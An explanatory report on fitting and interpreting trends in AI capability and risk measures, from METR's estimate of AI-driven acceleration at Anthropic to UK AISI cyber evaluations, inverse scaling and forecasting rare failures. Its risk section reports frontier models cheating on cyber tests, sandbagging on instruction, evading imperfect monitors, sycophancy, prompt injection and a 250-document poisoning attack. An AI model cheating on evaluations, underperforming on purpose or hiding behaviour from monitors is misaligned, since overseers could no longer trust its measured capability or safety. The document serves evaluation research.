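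These two strategies lead to different scaling laws. If the frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to i^(−1.2), ignoring the rare features should give an exponent of about 0.2, so doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%. With strong superposition, the exponent is close to 1, so doubling the width halves the loss. The researchers could switch between the strategies by changing weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, while keeping the data and widths the same. A curve fitted to models that use one strategy would therefore fail on models that use the other, and we would know that the change in strategy caused the failure.

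It is less certain that the same mechanism operates in real language models. Several families of open models have a fitted width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that this match doesn't identify what drives the loss across the whole network. The prediction also fails when feature frequencies fall steeply enough. A stronger test would be to change the amount of superposition in a language model and check whether its exponent changes accordingly.

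Evaluators testing a finished frontier model can remove a suspected cause only if it can be switched off, as tools and long reasoning can. If the model's score returns to the old trend without that feature, the feature is probably the cause. However, a model trained to rely on reasoning may do unusually badly without it, which would exaggerate reasoning's apparent effect. Repeating the test on several releases can also help distinguish a level shift from a slope change. If the gap between scores with and without the feature stays the same, the feature has shifted the level, while a gap that widens with each release suggests a change in slope.

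## Has frontier progress changed pace?

Analysts have reported that AI progress accelerated twice. The frontier, meaning the best model from any developer, began to improve faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models then began to improve faster in late 2025, and METR thinks that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explains most of the current speed-up.

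### The break of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. It also found a break in METR's time horizons, which have grown 40% faster since October 2024.

ECI scores rose unevenly. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and 13 months later the best score was only 1.5 points higher. The best score then rose by 15 points over the next eight months, with OpenAI's o1, the company's first full reasoning model, and by 12 points over the following 11 months, with Gemini 3 Pro.

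The slope before the break is hard to pin down. Simply joining the best scores at the start and end of each period gives these rates:

| Period | Best score at the start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | GLaM 109.0, GPT-4 Turbo 127.3 | 7.9 |
| March 2022 to April 2024 | GPT-3.5 118.6, GPT-4 Turbo 127.3 | 4.2 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo 127.3, Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 | 16.6 |

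Moving the start date three months later raises the speed-up from 2.1 times to 4.0 times. A line fitted to all the record-setting models is less sensitive to the start date, but it still depends on a few early models with very uncertain scores. GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133, a range equal to about a year of progress at the newer pace.

The April date is also odd if reasoning models caused the break, because OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The method could explain the early date. If two fitted lines have to meet, a sudden jump in September moves the meeting point earlier, because the second line has to start rising sooner to reach the higher scores. But Epoch also lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, at 132.3 in May 2024, five points above the April record. Some of the speed-up may therefore have come before reasoning models.

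For time horizons, the size of the break depends on who measures it. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The doubling time therefore fell from 7.6 months to 3.6, making growth 2.1 times as fast, compared with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 times. The tenfold figure uses METR's revised task suite of January 2026, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. Epoch's table ends in December 2025, so it probably used the older suite. If so, part of the extra acceleration comes from the change of tasks.

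The two measures roughly agree on the recent pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a rise of 16.6 points a year corresponds to 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase in the time horizon each year. This is weak confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from models in METR's own sample.

*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. The steeper slope would then be real but temporary, because a company can easily multiply its spending on a new training method by ten while that spending is small, but not when it is already a large part of the budget.

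### Eight curves on four metrics

The most careful test of the 2024 break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It covers four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each, where t is the number of years since the first model:

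| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant within each group |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a breakpoint, chosen by BIC | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
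| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the errors on the later data, then added one more observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch decided in advance that its main score would be the average error over the next six months, so it could not pick the forecast length that gave the most interesting result.

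Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. The first used only models that set a record, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either held flat between records or interpolated. The interpolated version matters because a company that releases more often can otherwise appear to progress faster. Epoch also dropped single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, and checked whether this changed which curve came out best. The main conclusions held for all four versions.

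Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, fitting reasoning models separately from the others gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, so both the level and the slope of the trend changed. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate.

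On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break.

Testing on later data protects well against curves that merely fit noise, but less well against hindsight. The reasoning split is a covariate that Epoch added after reasoning models had visibly pulled ahead. Nobody could have drawn a second line for reasoning models in June 2024, because there were no models to put on it. The label also covers several changes that, as Epoch points out, happened within a few months of one another: more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and training models to write out their reasoning.

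Later models without reasoning are a partial check, because they should have stayed on the old trend if reasoning alone made the difference. GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2, two such models from 2025, are about 3 points above the old trend line of 7.9 points a year, extended from April 2024. Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is nearly 7 points above it, though its score is very uncertain. The reasoning models o1 and GPT-5 are about 10 and 12 points above. So reasoning seems to account for most of the gap, but models without it have also risen above the old trend, perhaps because their developers used more reinforcement learning on them too.

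### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic tracks its own progress with the AECI. In the system cards it publishes with new models, it reports a slope ratio, which is the slope of the line through its recent frontier models divided by the slope of the line through its earlier ones. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed. A model counts as a frontier model only if it beats all of Anthropic's earlier models.

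The old line, fitted to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, rises about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. If the eight models were evenly spaced in time, the 95% prediction interval for the next one would extend about 3.1 times their scatter around the line in each direction, so Mythos would fall outside it if the scatter were below 1.9 points.

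Claude Opus 4.7 followed soon afterwards and scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error. It scored lower than Mythos, so it isn't included in the slope ratio. This is a weakness of the ratio, because Opus 4.7 is the better comparison with earlier Opus models. Mythos reportedly belongs to a new and larger tier, so some of its lead may come from its size. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos to provide much evidence about whether Mythos had sped up Anthropic's research.

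Estimates of the speed-up rose over the autumn. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card put it at 1.5 times or more, the Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9.

### METR's assessment of 5 November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the findings of METR staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, compute records and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

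METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the new one is about 26. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR added new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

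The interval describes the uncertainty under only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices, and 1.1 is hardly an acceleration. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

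METR judges more broadly that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, but there is considerable disagreement among them. METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising, according to the same summary, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to raise the overall pace.

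METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, wasn't the cause. Compute had already been growing for years. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, steady growth in compute produces a straight line, and only faster growth produces a steeper one. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year and accounted for half of the old progress. To double the overall pace on its own, compute would have to contribute three times as much as before, so it would have to grow 64-fold a year (4³). METR had access to Anthropic's training compute figures and would almost certainly have noticed such fast growth.

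This doesn't rule out money as a cause. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's probably grew faster. These totals include computing power used for experiments and customers as well as training. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who trace much of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending. They don't settle how much of the speed-up came from AI.

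Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions was redacted. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the public version must therefore rely on METR's judgment about ambiguous data, which METR acknowledges is far from ideal.

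Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

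The dispute is mostly about what kind of change METR measured. Four readings make different predictions:

| Reading | Anthropic's next models | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump at Mythos | Parallel to the old line and about 6 points above it | No related change |
| The 2024 reasoning gain arriving late | A steady line at about twice the old slope | One break each, at different dates |
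| AI speeding up research | A slope that stays high and may keep rising | A new break wherever AI helps research as much |
| An artefact of the indices | Faster progress mainly on tasks that are easy to check | The same pattern on similar benchmarks |

### One jump or a steeper line

A single jump can produce a high slope ratio even if the underlying slope never changed. Suppose Anthropic's models are spread evenly from October 2025 to October 2026, and that they follow the old line for the first half of the year and run 5.8 points above it for the second half. A straight line fitted to them has a slope of 13.6 + 1.5 × 5.8 = 22.3 points a year. The ratio of that to the old slope of 13.6 is 1.64, which is inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is therefore good evidence that something changed, but it can't rule out a single jump.

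The two readings become easier to tell apart as more models arrive. After a jump, the ratio in this example falls to 1.38 when the newer record covers 18 months and to 1.24 when it covers two years. If the slope has doubled instead, the ratio stays near 2.

thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump. These models are the best evidence available. In the example, the ratio should already have been drifting down by October, and the estimate went up instead when METR added them.

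I would put less weight on the exact size of the increase than on its direction.

 

The comparison is fair only if METR dated all the models by the same stage of development. Unreleased models have no release date, so an analyst has to use an earlier one, such as the end of training. If that date is three months before a typical release and the older models keep their release dates, the new models will appear 3.4 points above the old line even if progress has not accelerated. That gap is more than half the size of the Mythos jump.

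### Did the 2024 gain arrive late at Anthropic?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation for METR's findings, attributing the 2024 break in the frontier to a break in OpenAI's models, which dominated the frontier at the time. Anthropic's models had no break in 2024 but had one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If the second break had a new cause, such as AI coding agents, it seems strange that the frontier isn't now moving four times as fast as before 2024.

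Epoch's table supports the first half of this argument:

| Developer and period | First and last model | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2022 to August 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | 4.3 |
| OpenAI, August 2024 to December 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 17.1 |
| Anthropic, July 2023 to October 2024 | Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.6 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.5 |

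On these figures, OpenAI's pace roughly quadrupled, while Anthropic's rose by a quarter. Anthropic's early rate is very uncertain, because Claude 2's interval of 106 to 126 is consistent with anything from 7 to 22 points a year. Still, these figures provide no evidence of a large break at Anthropic in 2024.

The late arrival is harder to reconcile with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch tested with extended reasoning. It came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than the best Claude model of four months earlier. Anthropic therefore seems to have benefited at least somewhat from reasoning well before late 2025. The argument can still hold if the larger gain came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have started later, but outsiders don't have the training data to check.

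METR's view is closer to nostalgebraist's than the headlines suggest. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The disagreement is therefore mainly about 2026. Anthropic should stay on a steady new line if the cause was a delayed gain from reasoning, but the line should get steeper still if AI keeps getting better at research. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased further.

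OpenAI also uses AI agents in its research, so if agents had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, there would probably be a second break at OpenAI, but nostalgebraist sees only one there. This counts against AI as a general cause of the speedup, unless Anthropic's unreleased models help its researchers much more than OpenAI's agents help theirs.

### How much AI could have contributed

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because staff answered with little thought and because individual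 speedups don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the effect from code instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, because AI models can easily write more lines than a task needs. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

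Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, written when the best public models had 80% time horizons of a bit over an hour, estimates an overall speed-up of about 1.2 times. It notes that engineering is only part of research labour, that research also needs compute for experiments, and that perhaps 60% or 80% of progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more training compute and data.

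For example, suppose AI doubles research output, and the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of that output because experiments still need compute. Algorithms then improve 1.41 times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of progress and everything else is unchanged, overall progress is 0.7 × 1.41 + 0.3 = 1.29 times as fast.

METR's figures imply much more help from AI than this. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.8. In the same example, that would take a 4.6-fold increase in research output. That is well above Kwa's minimum but well below what the staff reported. The square root is only a guess, but any estimate of AI's contribution needs an assumption about how far labour can replace experiments.

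Anthropic's own estimates have also been close to a doubling for some time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly described AI's effect on its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

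### Benchmarks and real work

All these estimates could be too high if the indices exaggerate progress. For example, the ECI's scale could be stretched at the top, so that the same improvement earns more points there. In that case, every developer's line should steepen at about the same score. OpenAI's steepened when its best model scored about 129, and Anthropic's when its best model scored above 146, so a stretched scale can't easily explain both breaks.

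Overfitting is more plausible. Epoch notes that the three metrics that show an acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. This makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. EconoTimes reports that METR thinks its estimate could be too high because of overfitting to benchmarks or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. But METR also says in its summary that the estimate could be too low, since growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

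Naam compares the benchmarks with real work inside AI companies. On research tasks set by the companies' own staff, AI agents reach 80% success at a task length of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures include his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. He calculates that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

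Whether progress has accelerated depends on how fast task lengths are growing, not on how short they are. If real tasks were always 33 times harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, both trends would have the same slope. Four months is a short record for measuring growth, especially since OpenAI updated its method in November. Naam also had little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't released comparable figures. He agrees that Anthropic has accelerated on the public record, though he attributes much of this to catching up with the frontier. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that the whole industry has sped up on real research, but it can't settle whether Anthropic has.

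Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, since customers pay for help with their own work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. However, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster-growing company makes up more of the total, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does. Similarly, a frontier trend can steepen when a developer that is improving faster overtakes the leader.

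Anthropic's revenue did accelerate, though. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter came before any of the three unreleased models had finished training, and revenue also depends on prices, sales and available computing capacity.

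## Deviations in trends that measure risk

Researchers also fit curves to how often AI models do harmful things and to how well models could do them if asked. Deviations from these curves have the same four possible explanations, but the data are usually worse because harmful events are rare, evaluators run few trials, and test conditions tend to change from one model to the next.

### Rare events and few trials

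Suppose evaluators run a model 100 times and never see the behaviour they are looking for. The true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate there is a 4.8% chance (0.97^100) of seeing nothing in 100 trials. The 95% upper limit on the rate after n trials without the behaviour is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Getting the limit down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

Zero counts can hide a rising trend in a rare behaviour. If four successive models have true rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, there is a 22% chance that 100 trials of each will produce no events. If the fifth model, at 1.6%, then produces one, the behaviour seems to appear suddenly, although its rate doubled with each model. Zeros also have no logarithm, so analysts who fit a line to log rates often drop them. This keeps only the early models that happened to produce an event, which makes the trend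 look too flat. Fitting a binomial model directly to the counts avoids this bias.

Comparisons between models are also weak when they rest on few trials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

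Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models are equally good. Nine successes can be distributed among 20 runs in 167,960 ways, and in 62,120 of them one model gets at least six. The two-sided p-value is 0.37, so the result is weak evidence that Mythos is better at this range. With GPT-5.5 at three successes, Mythos would have needed nine to bring p below 0.05.

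If the true rates are 30% and 60%, evaluators need more than 40 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can sometimes afford this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long run on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400.

Mythos was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can complete the range, but it is weak evidence of how much the success rate has changed. Even if an earlier model had failed all ten of its attempts, the p-value for the difference would be 0.21.

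### Safeguards, effort and behaviour during tests

A risk score depends on what a model can do and on whether it does it during the test. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses to attempt 30% of the set, chosen at random, so it scores 28%. If its successor has the same ability but refuses only 5%, it scores 38%, and the trend rises by 10 points even though capability hasn't changed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both refusals and faulty tool use in a review of 6,390 test transcripts, so evaluators should count these separately from real failures.

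Evaluators can avoid some refusals by testing without safeguards. In one exercise with seven models, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. These tests measure a model's capability, which can rise even while the risk from the public version falls.

The results of tests with safeguards on depend on how hard the testers try to get past them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the second model's safeguards for certain malicious requests. A team that spent the same few hours on each model could easily conclude that the risk had disappeared.

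A risk measure can also improve because of something other than safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, on planning physical tasks. The share of safe plans was close to the product of feasibility (how often a plan can be carried out) and safety intention (a measure of safety awareness). Feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but safety intention ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. Larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked. Feasibility can't exceed 100%, so a curve fitted to the overall safety rate would predict further gains that better feasibility can't supply.

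Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. If newer models started to sandbag, their scores would fall below the capability trend, and progress would seem to have slowed.

Cheating can inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

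The cheating rates showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If each model had about 475 independent runs, the differences among the three GPT models are within the noise, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos is about three standard errors. AISI thinks training methods affect cheating more than capability does, so the developer is a likely missing factor.

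These rates are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor can miss cheating. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's attempts and 60% of the next model's, a constant true rate of 12.5% appears to fall from 10% to 7.5%. A risk trend can therefore appear to improve simply because models get better at hiding the behaviour.

### The UK's cyber trend

AISI follows METR's approach and tracks cyber ability with 80% time horizons on a suite of small hacking problems. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time.

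In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which the *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an upper bound. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. In its May post, AISI said it was unclear whether these results were "an isolated break" or part of a new, faster trend.

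The drop in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months partly reflects a different starting date. The first estimate covers models from early 2023 onwards, while the second starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A line fitted to both a slow period and a fast one gives a longer doubling time than a line fitted to the fast period alone. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar difference in a study by the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

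Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two new models and the trend. The models come from different companies, and both completed at least one cyber range, a test AISI doesn't use to calculate the trend. When AISI refitted the earlier trend leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

However, the size of the gap is very uncertain, because both models nearly reached the limit of the same test. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. With so few failures, the data put almost no upper limit on either model's horizon. If the listed times for those six tasks are too long, the horizon estimates for both models are too high.

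The token limit is the most obvious missing factor. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month pace. (The 14-hour figure is also longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the fitted curve.)

AISI used the same token limit for every model in the original trend, so a change in the limit can't have caused the jump. But a model that needs fewer tokens can do longer tasks within the limit. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires is proportional to the time it takes a person, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. So if the limit is what stops a model, halving the tokens it needs makes its horizon about 2 to 2.7 times longer, even if it can't solve anything new with unlimited tokens.

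Efficiency is probably only part of the explanation, because newer models also gained more from the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The 2.5-million-token limit seems to have hidden some of the acceleration.

Misspecification is also plausible. AISI fits an exponential curve, which assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time has been shrinking gradually, each new model will tend to land above the latest fit, and each refit will give a shorter doubling time. The results so far match this pattern, but they also match a regime change. Both new models appeared in April 2026, so their results can't show whether such a change was a level shift or a slope change.

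METR's data provide some evidence against a large, general change in slope. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons on software tasks doubled every 4.2 months with Mythos excluded, and every 4.0 months with it included. But METR's suite was also close to its limit, so a larger jump might not have shown up.

AISI was right to be cautious. The two models are good evidence that cyber capability exceeded the old trend, but they don't establish a new doubling time. To do that, AISI would need to test later models on harder tasks and retest older models on the same tasks. As of 25 November 2026, AISI had not listed another update to the cyber trend on its blog.

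### Trends that changed direction

Some trends point in the wrong direction outside the range of the original data. For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to collect tasks on which larger language models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. In one winning task, the model has to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models were more likely to write the original ending from memory.

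This looked like solid evidence because the tests covered five orders of magnitude of training compute, and on most tasks the decline appeared in the majority of model families, including some that the contestants couldn't access.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. Where performance recovered, the largest model often still scored close to or below the smallest.

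They suggested, but did not test, that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Suppose each question has two options and the smallest model guesses, scoring 50%. A medium model solves 10% of the questions, gets 60% wrong by doing the distractor task instead, and guesses on the rest, so it scores 25%. A large model solves 80%, gets 10% wrong because of the distractor, and guesses on the rest, so it scores 85%. An analyst who has only the first two models' scores would predict a further decline.

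The direction of the trend depended on the prompt as well as on scale. When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example to the prompt, the trends on all four tasks where performance had kept getting worse became flat or U-shaped.

The opposite reversal is more worrying for safety. McKenzie and colleagues tested models' resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing) and found that it first improved with scale and then got worse. Evaluators who had tested only the smaller models would have expected the problem to go away.

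More recent results are also mixed. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma-3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that safety generally improved with size but could decline in the largest models, which helped too readily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear) than the smaller one, while in Gemini 3.0 the larger models were slightly less sycophantic. This reversal from one generation to the next suggests that training choices can outweigh the effect of size.

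Choosing problems by their results can exaggerate inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. Picking problems because large models did worse on them also picks some where they did worse by chance, so the gap would probably shrink in a new set of runs. These problems made up only 4% to 11% of each benchmark, so the overall scores could still improve with size.

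### A trend with the wrong input

A risk curve can also use the wrong input variable. Researchers studying data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious documents to a model's training data, used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. Because larger models train on more text, that assumption made attacks on them look much harder.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered rather than their share of the training data. 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If a constant share were necessary, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 on the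 largest.

As model size grows, the required number of documents hardly changes, but the required share falls more than 20-fold. An analyst who plotted the share might conclude that larger models become much more vulnerable. The practical risk still rises, because a fixed number of documents is easier to hide in a larger dataset.

The result may not hold for more complex behaviours or for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Model size and document count may also not be the only inputs that matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data also depends on how far its training has progressed.

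### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A model that seems safe in 1,000 test queries may still fail when users send it millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures before anyone sees one.

They start with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Asking once gives only a yes or a no, but researchers can estimate p by asking many times or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the model's token probabilities. A query with p = 0.0001 will almost always look harmless when tried once.

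The next step is to forecast the most dangerous queries in a larger deployment. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score ψ = −ln(−ln p). If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n this gives

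−ln Q(n) = K · n^(−c)

They estimate K and c from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The value of −ln Q then falls by a third with every tenfold increase in n, which gives the other rows.

| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
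| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million independent queries has a 0.000001 probability of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

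Across the wider range, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of those forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In many of these cases, though, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

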